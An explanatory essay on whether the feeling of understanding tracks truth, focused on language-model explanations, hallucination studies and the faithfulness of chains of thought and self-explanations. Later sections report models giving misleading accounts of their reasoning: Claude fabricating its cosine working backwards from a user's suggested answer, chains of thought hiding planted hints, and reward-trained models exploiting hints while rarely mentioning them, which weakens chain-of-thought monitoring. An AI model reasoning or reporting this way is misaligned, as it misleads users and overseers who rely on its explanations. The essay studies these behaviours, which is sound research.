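The feeling is evidence for an answer only if t is greater than f. If true and false answers are equally satisfying, the formula reduces to b, and the feeling gives the listener no information about whether the answer is true. The invented figures below illustrate how much the setting matters. In all three rows, a true answer satisfies the listener 80 percent of the time.

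| Setting | True answers (b) | False answers that satisfy (f) | Satisfying answers that are true | Unsatisfying answers that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A good garage explains a breakdown** | 90% | 40% | 95% | 75% |
| **Rival theories answer an open question** | 30% | 40% | 46% | 13% |
| **Someone has polished the false theories** | 30% | 95% | 27% | 63% |

In the garage, nearly all satisfying answers are true, but mainly because the mechanics are good, since most of their unsatisfying answers are true too. In the second row, the feeling is just as sensitive to truth, and it raises the chance that an answer is true from 30 to 46 percent. That makes it useful evidence, but someone who accepted every satisfying theory would be wrong more than half the time. In the last row, which is the situation Nguyen worries about, the false theories are more satisfying than the true ones, so satisfaction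 is evidence against an answer.

Expertise can lower f, as it seems to do when neuroscientists read irrelevant claims about the brain. Feedback can also help if it is quick and hard to misread. A mechanic who has the wrong explanation will usually find out when the car still doesn't start. Trout describes the opposite situation in hiring. Interviewers who don't use a fixed set of questions often feel that they can read people, yet simple statistical formulas predict performance better, and the interviews can make the interviewers' own predictions worse. Interviewers never find out how the people they rejected would have done, so they can keep feeling that they understood a candidate however often they are wrong.

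## When a language model explains the world

A person who asks a language model why leaves change colour in autumn rarely gets the kind of quick feedback a mechanic gets when a repair fails. How much she can trust her sense of understanding therefore depends on how often the model's answers are true and how satisfying its false answers are. The way developers train the model affects both.

### What training rewards

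A language model first learns to continue text from human writing, much of which explains things correctly. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (Floridi, Morley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about how jellyfish reproduce. The model's training text contained many descriptions of jellyfish life cycles, so a similar description is a likely continuation of the question, and the model produces it without consulting a biology database. The training text also contained many sentences in which "because" introduces a reason, so the model's answers take the form of explanations.

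This training favours what people often write, which only partly overlaps with what is true. Floridi and colleagues point out that a model trained only on astrological writing would give astrologically plausible answers. They expect ordinary models to do well on common questions, such as why a car won't start on a cold morning. (Cold weakens the battery and thickens the oil, and many people have written about this.) They expect more mistakes about unusual cases, such as a patient with a rare disease whose symptoms suggest a better-known one.

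Floridi and colleagues also argue that a language model proposes explanations but never tests them, unless someone connects it to another system that can. They think it comes up with these explanations by association, without reasoning. That claim is open to doubt, because researchers who traced the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku found parts of the model working out a sum. But even a system that reasons well can be wrong about the world if it never checks its conclusions.

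Developers then usually tune the model on human ratings. People compare answers to the same question, and further training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Raters can reward an explanation for being true only if they can recognise that it is. Otherwise they will reward whatever satisfies them, and they may be as easily impressed as the novices who read irrelevant neuroscience.

The evidence that this happens is mostly indirect. Floridi and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Sharma and others, which found that people often preferred a convincingly written answer that agreed with them to a correct one. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites a later finding that training models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more inclined to agree with the user. Training on ratings is different from training for warmth,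 but it could have a similar effect, since raters may well like warm answers.

In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) describes the problem using the philosopher Peter Lipton's distinction between "lovely" explanations, which are elegant, simple and unifying, and "likely" ones, which are probably true. Chacón Sartori thinks training pushes models towards lovely explanations. If so, tuning may make false answers more satisfying along with true ones. Nguyen worried about people who make a false system appealing to deceive others, but tuning could have a similar effect without anyone intending it.

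### How often the answers are false

Several publications from 2026 report how often models state falsehoods as facts, which researchers call hallucination. They measure answers to factual questions rather than explanations. *Governing at Machine Speed* (2026) cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which found rates from 22 to 94 percent across 26 leading models. Accuracy also varies with the test conditions. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was 98.2 percent accurate under some and 64.4 percent under others.

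*HalluScore* (2026) tested models on Arabic questions that tend to provoke errors. About 36 percent of the answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet contained factual errors, compared with more than 80 percent from OpenAI's o3. Every model made errors on questions with a false premise. Why-questions carry this risk because they always presuppose that something is true. The right response to "Why is the Earth nearer the Sun in July?" is that it isn't, and a model that accepts the premise has to invent a reason.

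*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 35 models on questions about documents, including trap questions about things that did not exist. Even with the shortest documents, 17 models made up answers to more than a quarter of the trap questions, while the best model did so for 1.2 percent. Most models got worse with longer documents, and GLM 4.6's rate rose from 7 to 70 percent.

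The tests with trap questions and false premises are designed to cause mistakes, so they probably exaggerate how often a model is wrong about an ordinary question, such as why leaves change colour. They may also miss a kind of mistake common in explanations. o3's answers in *HalluScore* averaged only five words, which leaves little room to be partly right. Two Claude models that averaged more than 20 words made fewer outright errors but had a larger share of partly false answers. An explanation usually runs to several sentences, and it can get every fact right but overstate how much one of them explains, as the answer about Sydney's warm January did.

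### Does the explainer have to understand?

On one view, it doesn't matter whether a language model understands anything, because the information is in its answer. Lewis held that explaining is giving information about causes. If so, a source can explain without understanding, as Skow's patient would if she repeated what her pharmacist said about grapefruit. Floridi and colleagues partly agree. They say that if a model produces the same hypothesis a person would have reached, the difference in process may not affect the content of the hypothesis, though it may affect whether anyone is justified in believing it.

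Achinstein holds that speakers explain something only if they believe the answer they give. If language models have no beliefs, as Floridi and colleagues hold, he would not say that they explain. The people who rated the vice-president's explanation might also hesitate to say so, since his own understanding mattered so much to them. But a model's text can still correctly answer a why-question, even if producing it doesn't count as explaining.

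The more serious worry is that the listener can't rely on such a source. When a person gives a coherent explanation of why something works, we usually take it as a sign that they know. Chacón Sartori tested whether this sign is reliable in language models by giving them two technical tasks. One was to make a program run faster by choosing among 12 hints to the compiler, the software that translates code into machine instructions. The other was to improve the training of a neural network by adjusting 24 settings. At each step, the model chose a change and explained why it should help. Chacón Sartori then recorded whether the change had helped and whether the measurements had moved as the explanation predicted.

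With the compiler, 72 percent of the changes helped, but only 41 percent of the explanations matched the measurements. In one case, the model proposed a change that was supposed to reduce cache misses, which occur when a processor fails to find data in its fast memory. The program ran up to 1.3 percent faster, but the rate of cache misses stayed at about 22.2 percent, so something else must have made the difference. With the neural network, 90 percent of the explanations matched, but only 60 percent of the changes helped. For example, the model correctly identified what had made the training unstable, but after the change it proposed, the network's error rose from 0.77 to 1.17.

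These results come from only two tasks, and Chacón Sartori acknowledges that the tasks differ in several ways that might account for the contrast. A measurement can also move as predicted by coincidence. The experiments do show that a model's explanation may be wrong even when its advice is good. (The published case study used Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, so this evidence is less than a year old.)

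Chacón Sartori suggests that the explanations were better in the neural-network task because the model had direct access to the relevant measurements, whereas the compiler measurements gave only a rough indication of what was happening inside the processor. If that is right, a model's explanation is reliable when something connects it to the facts, such as measurements or the writings of people who investigated the question. Botanists have studied why leaves change colour, and a model can pass on what they found. Nobody had written about why the particular program in the compiler task sped up, so the model could only offer the sort of reason that usually applies.

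A language model may pass on what botanists found, or it may make up an answer that happens to be true. A listener who can't tell which it did may be right only by luck. If the model is passing on the botanists' findings, she is like Kvanvig's reader with the one accurate history book, and Pritchard would say that she can still understand. If the model made up the answer, he would probably deny that she understands.

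### Explanations for different readers

A true explanation can still fail to help the person who asked for it. *ELI-Why* tested how well models adapt their explanations to readers with different levels of education. The study used examples from a list of 50 why-questions, such as "Why are polar bears white?", to prompt GPT-4 to write about 30,000 more. Manual filtering removed duplicates and invalid questions. To exclude questions that were too specialised, the study kept only those that three out of three crowdworkers thought they could answer with some help. This left 13,392 questions, slightly more than half of them outside science and technology.

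GPT-4 then wrote explanations for readers with an elementary-school, high-school or graduate education. Three smaller models did the same, but human judges saw only GPT-4's explanations. For comparison, the researchers searched the web for explanations of 40 of the questions at each level. They took simple ones from Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five" forum and advanced ones from research papers.

In the first study, people read GPT-4's explanations of 400 questions and guessed which readers each explanation was for. The majority guess was right about half the time, compared with 79 percent for the explanations from the web. People thought most of GPT-4's explanations were for high-school readers. The explanations got longer as the intended level rose, from an average of 4.6 sentences to 8.5, and used more uncommon words. But most of them scored between high school and college level on standard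 readability formulas.

In the second study, people judged explanations for themselves, counting one as informative if it introduced a concept that was new to them and connected it to something they already knew. Someone who found nothing new got a harder explanation, and someone who couldn't connect the new concept to anything got an easier one. *ELI-Why* illustrates the second problem with an answer to "Why is the sky blue?" According to the answer, only a third of the blue overhead comes from Rayleigh scattering at a solar zenith angle of 90 degrees (when the Sun is on the horizon). A high-school reader would learn some new terms but not why the sky is blue.

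GPT-4's explanations were on average about a fifth less informative than those from the web. They did worst with highly educated readers. People with graduate degrees in physics found an informative explanation at their own level for only 19 percent of the questions. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to GPT-4, because two researchers searched for each web explanation independently and then agreed on the best one, which is more effort than most people would make. The version of GPT-4 also dates from June 2023, more than three years ago.

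The study doesn't show how much anyone learned, because it relied on what readers reported and did not test them afterwards. Readers also did not have to judge whether an explanation was true, so a false one could easily count as informative by this definition. For example, the false claim that the Earth is nearer the Sun in July could count as informative to anyone who had not heard it before.

### Confidence in the answers

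*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured whether people can tell from a model's explanation how likely its answer is to be right. For each question, the 301 participants read the question and the model's explanation of its answer, then estimated the probability that the answer was correct. Many of the questions were multiple-choice questions from academic subjects, on which people without special training do little better than chance, so the participants had to rely largely on the explanation.

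The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own probabilities. To answer a multiple-choice question, a model assigns a probability to each of the letters A, B, C and D. If it gives C 0.46 and the others less, it picks C, but it is far from certain. Its explanation may not reveal this uncertainty. In a hypothetical example from the paper, a reader of such an explanation puts the chance that C is correct at 0.95.

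People who read the models' standard explanations tended to overestimate how accurate the models were. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate, just as people in the neuroscience experiments found longer explanations more satisfying. When an explanation began with words that reflected the model's confidence, such as a statement of uncertainty, people estimated its accuracy better and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

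Steyvers and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, which are about three years old, and a small version of GPT-4o that is just over two years old. They chose many questions about which the models were unsure, so the models answered only 50 to 63 percent correctly. Newer models make fewer mistakes on questions like these, which would make high confidence more appropriate, but greater accuracy alone would not help a reader notice the remaining mistakes.

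*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness — Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong* (2023) had people judge whether claims were true, with or without help. People who had help were confident when they judged correctly, but their average confidence was also above 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1, when they judged wrongly. They were less confident after reading a model's explanation than after reading search passages, so the explanations alone did not cause their overconfidence. The study is from October 2023, so its models are now at least three years old.

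### Explaining right and wrong answers alike

Palod and colleagues tested what happens when a model explains a wrong answer. They recruited high-school graduates online and showed each eight problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. DeepSeek R1, a model that writes a long chain of intermediate text before its answer, had answered four correctly and four incorrectly. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment. Most could follow some of the reasoning but could not solve the problems themselves.

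The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions:

- the answer alone;
- the answer with R1's full intermediate text, or reasoning trace;
- the answer with a short summary of that trace;
- the answer with a one-sided explanation of why it was correct;
- the answer with a two-sided explanation, which argued both for and against it.

Another model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the explanations, and GPT-4o-mini wrote the summaries. For the one-sided explanations, V3 was instructed to explain why the answer was correct, even when it was wrong. R1 and V3 are a little under two years old, and GPT-4o-mini is just over two.

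One problem asked for the integral of x² cos x / (1 + eˣ) from −π/2 to π/2. R1 correctly answered π²/4 − 2. The one-sided explanation replaced x with −x and added the result to the original. Since 1/(1 + eˣ) and 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) add up to 1, the sum is the integral of x² cos x, which is easy to solve, and the original integral is half of it. The two-sided explanation gave much the same argument, then listed possible mistakes, such as forgetting to take half. The list didn't show that R1 had made a mistake, but it might lead a reader to look for one.

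The paper reports how often people judged correctly (accuracy) and how often they accepted right answers (recall). We can work out from these how often they accepted wrong ones. Half the answers were wrong, so accuracy is the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. This gives

wrong answers accepted = 1 + recall − 2 × accuracy

- Answer alone: 1 + 0.609 − 2 × 0.538 = 0.533
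- One-sided explanation: 1 + 0.750 − 2 × 0.583 = 0.584
- Two-sided explanation: 1 + 0.677 − 2 × 0.604 = 0.469

The paper also counts these directly, with slightly different results because its tables are slightly inconsistent. The table below uses the direct counts. Its last column shows how often people said the text had helped them understand how the model reached its answer.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | Found it helpful |
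|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Answer alone** | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | – |
| **One-sided explanation** | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 83.0% |
| **Two-sided explanation** | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 72.4% |
| **Reasoning trace** | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 56.5% |
| **Summary of the trace** | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 64.0% |

The paper's table doesn't support its abstract, which says that reasoning traces and explanations written after the answer are "persuasive but not informative" and that only two-sided explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones. People who saw the trace judged answers as accurately as those who saw the two-sided explanation. Compared with people who saw the answer alone, they accepted about 15 percentage points more of the right answers and no more of the wrong ones. The summary also led people to accept more right answers and slightly fewer wrong ones. The one-sided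 explanation increased acceptance of wrong answers, but it increased acceptance of right ones by more.

The significance tests are not enough to support the claim. Palod and colleagues compared every other condition with the two-sided explanation and found two relevant differences. People who saw only the answer judged less accurately (p = 0.032), and people who saw a one-sided explanation accepted more wrong answers (p = 0.017). The two-sided explanation did not significantly reduce acceptance of wrong answers compared with the answer alone (p = 0.156) or the trace (p = 0.139). They never tested the trace against the answer alone. Since the trace and the two-sided explanation were almost equally good, the trace would probably have done better in that test too.

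Both significant results are also fairly weak. There were four comparisons for each outcome, and a common correction for this would require p to be below 0.0125. A simpler comparison of accuracy between the two-sided explanation and the answer alone gives a difference of 7.3 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −2.6 to 17.0. The study's conclusion that arguments on both sides help may well be right, but 25 people in each group are too few to show that nothing else does.

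The results also depended on what people already knew. Those who said they knew the answer to a problem did best with the answer alone, judging correctly 80 percent of the time. Those who thought they might solve it with more time did best with both sides (64 percent, against 47 percent with the answer alone). Those who could not solve it did slightly better with the trace (59 percent) than with both sides (57 percent). This last group was of most interest to the researchers because it had to rely on the explanation.

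Earlier research gives more support to the general worry. Palod and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kim and others, including Lombrozo, in which explanations from a language model made people rely more on its answers, whether correct or incorrect. Showing sources reduced reliance on the incorrect answers, as did inconsistencies in the explanations.

In everyday use, a good model will answer far fewer than half of common questions wrongly. Suppose that 95 percent of its answers are right, and that people accept right and wrong answers as often as they did after one-sided explanations in this study. Then 96 percent of the answers they accept will be right, but so will 92 percent of those they reject. They will still believe most of the false answers, and they would judge more answers correctly if they accepted everything.

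The ratings of helpfulness make it possible to check whether the feeling of understanding tracked the truth. Take 100 cases in which someone found a one-sided explanation helpful:

1. They accepted the answer in 69.3 of them, and 42.6 percent of those answers were wrong. That makes 39.8 right answers and 29.5 wrong ones.
2. They judged correctly in 59.6 cases. Of these, 39.8 were right answers they accepted, so the other 19.8 were wrong answers they rejected.
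3. In total, 49.3 of the answers were wrong and 50.7 were right.

Whether people found a one-sided explanation helpful had almost nothing to do with whether the answer was right. Since half of all the answers in the study were right, the results imply that people found these explanations helpful for about 84 percent of the right answers and 82 percent of the wrong ones. For the reasoning traces, the figures are 62 and 51 percent, so finding a trace helpful was slightly better evidence that the answer was right. But people relied on that evidence far too much. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87 percent of the time and were correct about whether it was right 56 percent of the time. When they didn't find it helpful, they accepted only 36 percent of the answers and were correct 67 percent of the time.

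These ratings concern how the model reached its answer. People gave the highest ratings to the one-sided explanations, even though R1 had produced the answers and a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the explanations.

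## Does a model's self-explanation report what caused its answer?

People can find an explanation of a model's answer helpful even when a different model wrote it, as they did with V3's explanations of R1's answers. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two qualities that are easy to confuse in such cases: plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that led the model to its output.

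When someone asks why a model gave a certain answer, the informational condition requires faithfulness. Plausibility is close to the sense-of-understanding condition, though in the neuroscience experiments people's feeling of understanding rose more than their conviction.

### Why readers can't judge faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can't tell by reading an explanation whether it is faithful. To tell, they would need to already know how the model reached its output, in which case they would not need the explanation. Human ratings of explanations therefore measure plausibility.

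Measuring how well people perform with a model's explanations doesn't show whether those explanations report what caused its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the words in a text that supposedly mattered most to a model's decision. The system highlights random nouns and verbs when the model is right, and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users learn to distrust answers that come with highlighted punctuation, so they get better at spotting mistakes. Yet every explanation is false, because the highlighted text had nothing to do with the decision.

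A faithful explanation may also look worse than an unfaithful one, because if a model gives a wrong answer for a silly reason, a faithful explanation has to include that reason. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about the opposite case, in which a judge reads a convincing but unfaithful explanation of a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

Jacovi and Goldberg don't expect any explanation to be perfectly faithful, since it has to be much simpler than the computation it describes. They suggest asking how faithful an explanation is for a given model, task or kind of input. Lewis likewise held that every explanation is partial.

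### Sarkar's argument

Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of France, gets the answer "Paris", and asks why it said that. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, points out that the model answers the second question the same way as the first, by predicting one piece of text after another, without inspecting how it arrived at "Paris". A report of how it arrived there would have to draw on the model's training data, its parameters (the numbers that training sets), or its activations (the numbers it calculates while processing a particular text). If the model can't access any of these when it writes the explanation, the explanation can't be such a report.

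Sarkar calls a model's self-explanations "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they seem to describe. Asking for the answer and the explanation together may change the answer, but the explanation is still predicted text. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) make a milder version of this argument in *From Plausible to Actionable*. They think self-explanations are unlikely to reflect real introspection, but don't rule it out, and call them "highly plausible, questionably faithful".

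The milder version is better, because Sarkar's argument depends on the model having no access to its earlier computation. A running model has no access to its training data, but it has partial access to its earlier activations. A language model processes text in layers, some of which, called attention layers, move information between positions in the text. While the model predicts the words of its explanation, it can therefore use activations from the positions where it read the question and gave its answer. Some of those activations hold intermediate results of the computation that Sarkar says is inaccessible.

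A self-explanation could in principle report what caused the answer, even though the model produces both by the same kind of text prediction. To find out whether it does, researchers have to compare the explanation with what happened inside the model.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues made this comparison for the sum 36 + 59, which Claude 3.5 Haiku said it had worked out by carrying the 1. Their tracing found two pathways running side by side:

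1. One pathway estimates the total. It treats the sum as something near 36 plus something near 60 and arrives at a total near 92.
2. The other works out the last digit exactly. The model has memorised that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.
3. The model combines the two results. The number nearest 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

The model's account is partly right, because it did combine the 6 with the 9. But it also described carrying the 1 from 15 into the tens column, and the researchers found no such step when they traced the computation. The 9 in 95 came from the estimate. The researchers also traced the longer conversation, in which the user then asked for the method, and found the same pathways behind the answer.

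Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model's explanation of how it adds differs from its actual computation because it learned the two in different ways. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, most of which presumably describe the school method. Its ability to add came from whatever internal changes improved its predictions, and neither process required the explanation to match the computation.

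The evidence for the pathways comes partly from experiments that altered them. The component that handles 6 plus 9 was also active when Claude completed a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 dates from 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers swapped this component for the one that handles 9 plus 9, the model gave the year as 1998. The change in the last digit from 5 to 8 is hard to explain unless the component is labeled correctly.

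Still, Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captures a small fraction of the computation. It can't rule out a carrying step in the part it doesn't capture. The study also covers only one small model from 2024.

Claude gave its account of the sum after it had answered. A chain of thought can also be unfaithful, even though it comes before the answer and the model can use it to work the answer out. In another of the study's examples, Claude was asked to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the user said they had worked it out by hand and got 4. Claude's written working gave the cosine as 0.8. The tracing showed that it got this figure by working backwards from the user's answer, dividing 4 by 5. (The cosine is about 0.76 if the angle is in radians.) When the researchers changed the number that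 the user suggested, Claude's working changed to reach the new number. With a problem it could solve, the square root of 64, it got 8 no matter what the user suggested.

### Planting a hint

Few researchers can trace a model's internal computation, but anyone can change what a user says and see whether the answer changes. Miles Turpin and colleagues built a test on this idea in 2023. According to Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, they found that models' answers followed cues in the prompt, such as an answer attributed to an authority, that the chains of thought never mentioned. Young's own version of the test has four steps:

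1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the same question with a hint that points to a wrong option, for example that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of the cases kept in step 3 that pass step 4. Because the two prompts differ only in the hint, a switch to the hinted option is good but imperfect evidence that the hint caused it. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that removing a single comma can change a model's answer. Suppose adding any sentence sent 9 percent of answers to another option at random. With four options, a third of those, or 3 percent of all answers, would land on the hinted one. Young's models switched to the hinted option in 20 to 45 percent of runs, depending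 on the model, so most switches would still be due to the hint.

In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues ran the test on two models that write long chains of thought. Young reports that when a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 percent of the time. Chen and colleagues also looked at models that had learned to exploit such hints more often because training rewarded it. These models mentioned the hints less than 2 percent of the time.

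Young tested 12 models whose parameters anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. One kind only rearranged the options and rarely worked. The other five led models to switch their answers 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4, which Young used to judge the chains of thought, found that 69.7 percent acknowledged the hint. The rate ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and was only weakly related to model size.

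These rates are much higher than Chen's, but they don't show that models have become more faithful. R1 was in both studies, and its rate was 39 percent in Chen's and 74.8 percent in Young's. To explain the difference, Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his judge was more lenient, and that the company serving R1 may have updated it.

The judging matters a great deal. Young also scored the chains in a second way, by searching them for telltale words such as "professor" and sending only the chains without a match to a panel of three models. The two methods often disagree:

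| What the hint said | Switches | Acknowledged, according to Sonnet | Acknowledged, according to the word search and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The model chose this answer before** | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| **A professor believes this answer** | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| **A tag in the prompt gives this answer** | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| **The automatic grader expects this answer** | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
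| **Someone obtained this answer without permission** | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Sonnet had to judge whether the chain relied on the hint to reach its answer, a stricter standard than mentioning it. The figures for the professor suggest that nearly every chain mentioned him, but that almost half then gave other reasons for his answer. Young writes that about a quarter of R1's chains contain no acknowledgment of the hint. But his word search found hint-related words in 95.5 percent of them, so many of the chains in that quarter probably mentioned the hint without acknowledging that it determined the answer.

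Young's figures have another possible weakness. To save space, he cut the chains to 4,000 characters before showing them to the panel. If he also cut them for Sonnet, which got the same prompt, Sonnet would have missed anything after that point. The median chain from one of the models, OLMo-3-7B-Think, was 3,818 tokens (words or pieces of words), very roughly 15,000 characters.

Users often read only the final answer and the short explanation that comes with it. Young's word search found signs of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the chains of thought but in only 28.6 percent of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. Young concludes that models recognise the hint's influence and systematically suppress it. The word counts don't establish this, because final answers are usually shorter than the chains and leave most things out, and a model can write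 the word "professor" in its chain without recognising the hint's influence. Whatever the reason, a user who reads only the final answer usually won't learn about the hint.

### What a missing hint shows

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) objects mainly that the test mistakes incomplete explanations for unfaithful ones. A chain of thought compresses a vast computation into a few sentences, so it may omit the hint even though everything it says about the process is true.

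They first reproduced the usual result with three small models, which switched to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint in at least 80 percent of the cases. Then they examined the chains that had failed the test. In one check, they replaced the whole chain with three dots to see whether the model still gave the same answer. In many settings, more than 20 percent of the answers changed, so the chains in those cases had affected the answer.

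Another check was to split the effect of the hint in two. The numbers here are invented. Say the model gives the hinted option a probability of

- 10 percent with no hint and its original chain of thought;
- 30 percent with the hint added but the original chain kept;
- 50 percent with no hint but with the chain it wrote when it had seen the hint.

The hint's direct effect is then 20 percentage points, and its indirect effect, through the chain, is 40. Zaman and Srivastava used chains that didn't mention the hint. With the hint about the professor, they found an indirect effect in all three small models and on all three sets of questions.

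These results suggest that a chain of thought isn't just added after the model has settled on its answer, but they don't show that what the chain says is true. Claude's written working on the cosine presumably also helped produce its final answer, since Claude went on to multiply 0.8 by 5, yet the working was misleading about where the 0.8 came from.

Zaman and Srivastava's third argument is weaker. They had each model answer the same question many times and calculated the chance that at least one of k chains would mention the hint. For the professor hint and one model, Google's gemma-3-4b-it, this chance was close to 90 percent with 16 chains. They take the rise as a sign that the model's explanations are incomplete rather than unfaithful, and say that it doesn't fit with faithfulness occurring at random. But the chance of at least one mention can only go up as k grows. If each chain independently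 had a probability p of mentioning the hint, the chance would be

1 − (1 − p)¹⁶

and it would reach 90 percent when p is only about 13 percent. A user who reads a single chain would then miss the hint about seven times in eight. With the other two kinds of hint, extra chains made little difference in the small models, so those models hardly ever mentioned them.

The study also relied on a model to decide which chains mentioned the hint, and the model did this poorly. Only 36 percent of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31 percent of the real ones. It still agreed with the researchers 80 percent of the time, because mentions were rare. The researchers repeated the first check, and a related one, on chains that contained none of the hint's words and reached the same conclusions.

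Zaman and Srivastava are right that a missing hint doesn't prove that the rest of the chain is false. How much the omission matters depends on which alternative answer the model's choice is compared with. Suppose a model answers A on its own and C after reading about the professor. The chemistry its chain gives in favour of C may correctly explain part of why it chose C rather than D. But it can't explain why the model chose C rather than A, because the model had the same chemistry available when it chose A. The hint caused that change, and the test keeps only cases where the hint changed the answer.

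A model may mention some hints and leave out others. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which R1 acknowledged harmful hints in logic puzzles 94.6 percent of the time but helpful ones less than 2 percent. Anyone who monitors a model by reading its chain of thought has to allow for such omissions.

### Can a model detect its own states?

Hint tests compare a model's account with a cause in the prompt. Other experiments test whether a model's statements about itself depend at all on what happens inside it. Binder and colleagues trained models to predict how they would behave in imaginary situations. Each model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model that had been trained on the first model's behaviour. Binder and colleagues concluded that a model has privileged access to itself. Song and colleagues replied that models are generally good at predicting similar models,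 and a model is most similar to itself.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, reviews this dispute and agrees that such predictions don't demonstrate introspection. He sets a stricter standard. The model's description of its state has to be accurate and has to depend on that state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. The model can't have inferred the state from its own earlier output. It also has to register the state as its own before describing it. Lindsey tests this last requirement only indirectly.

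To apply this standard, Lindsey needed to know what was in the model's internal state, so he put a known concept there. He recorded the model's activations as it prepared to talk about a word such as "dust", then subtracted its average activations for other words to get a pattern that represented dust. He told the model that he might inject a thought into its network, added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it noticed anything.

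Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic's leading model when he ran the experiments, succeeded about 20 percent of the time. To count as a success, it had to say that it detected a thought before naming the concept, and then name it correctly. Several controls make the result hard to dismiss:

- In 100 trials without an injection, the model never claimed to detect one. (The true rate of false alarms could still be as high as 3 percent.)
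- The injections didn't make it answer yes more often to unrelated questions, so they had not just made it agreeable.
- It might have claimed to detect a thought only as an excuse to talk about the concept. Lindsey therefore invited it to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing. It still succeeded in 18 percent of 50 trials.

The 20 percent rate is for the layer and strength that worked best. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the injections, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the concept. He adds that the model often gives details of its supposed experience, such as calling the thought "overly intense", and that these details may be made up.

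In another of Lindsey's experiments, he asked the model for the first word that came to mind when it read a certain sentence, but replaced its reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually said it was an accident. If Lindsey injected the pattern for bread into the model's activations at the earlier sentence, it more often accepted the word as its own. Injecting a different word, or injecting bread after the reply, didn't have the same effect. The text was the same each time, so the model must have drawn on its earlier activations and not just on the words, which is the kind of access that Sarkar's argument rules out.

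But even with this access, the model's explanations could be false. When it accepted "bread" as its own, it also made up a reason why bread had come to mind.

Later work has confirmed parts of Lindsey's result and qualified others. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues) found that models again detected a moderate share of injections without any false alarms. They did best when playing the assistant that developers train them to be, so the ability seems to depend largely on that training. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment with large open models and found that they could often tell that something was unusual without being able to say what it was. These models tended to guess common, concrete things such as an apple.

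A model's internal states may also contain information that its reports leave out. In *Latent Introspection*, a model answered that no concept had been injected, although its internal states contained clear signs of one. When the researchers gave it accurate information about how such introspection might work, its sensitivity to injections rose from 0.3 to 39.9 percent, with only 0.6 percent more false alarms. Training can also help. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) describes a fairly small model that learned to report briefly injected concepts, including some that did not appear in training, such as a volcano.

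Noticing a planted concept is far from explaining an answer. The closest evidence comes from a study by Plunkett and colleagues, which Lindsey describes. They trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to make choices by giving randomly chosen weights to different features of the options. The models could then say fairly accurately how much weight they gave each feature, without seeing any of their own choices, and further training made them better at it. So the models gave true information about what their choices depended on, but the researchers had just trained these preferences into them. Nobody has shown that a model can similarly describe the pathways it uses to add.

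### People make up reasons too

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little or no introspective access to their higher mental processes. In one experiment, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When Nisbett and Wilson asked why, nobody mentioned the position.

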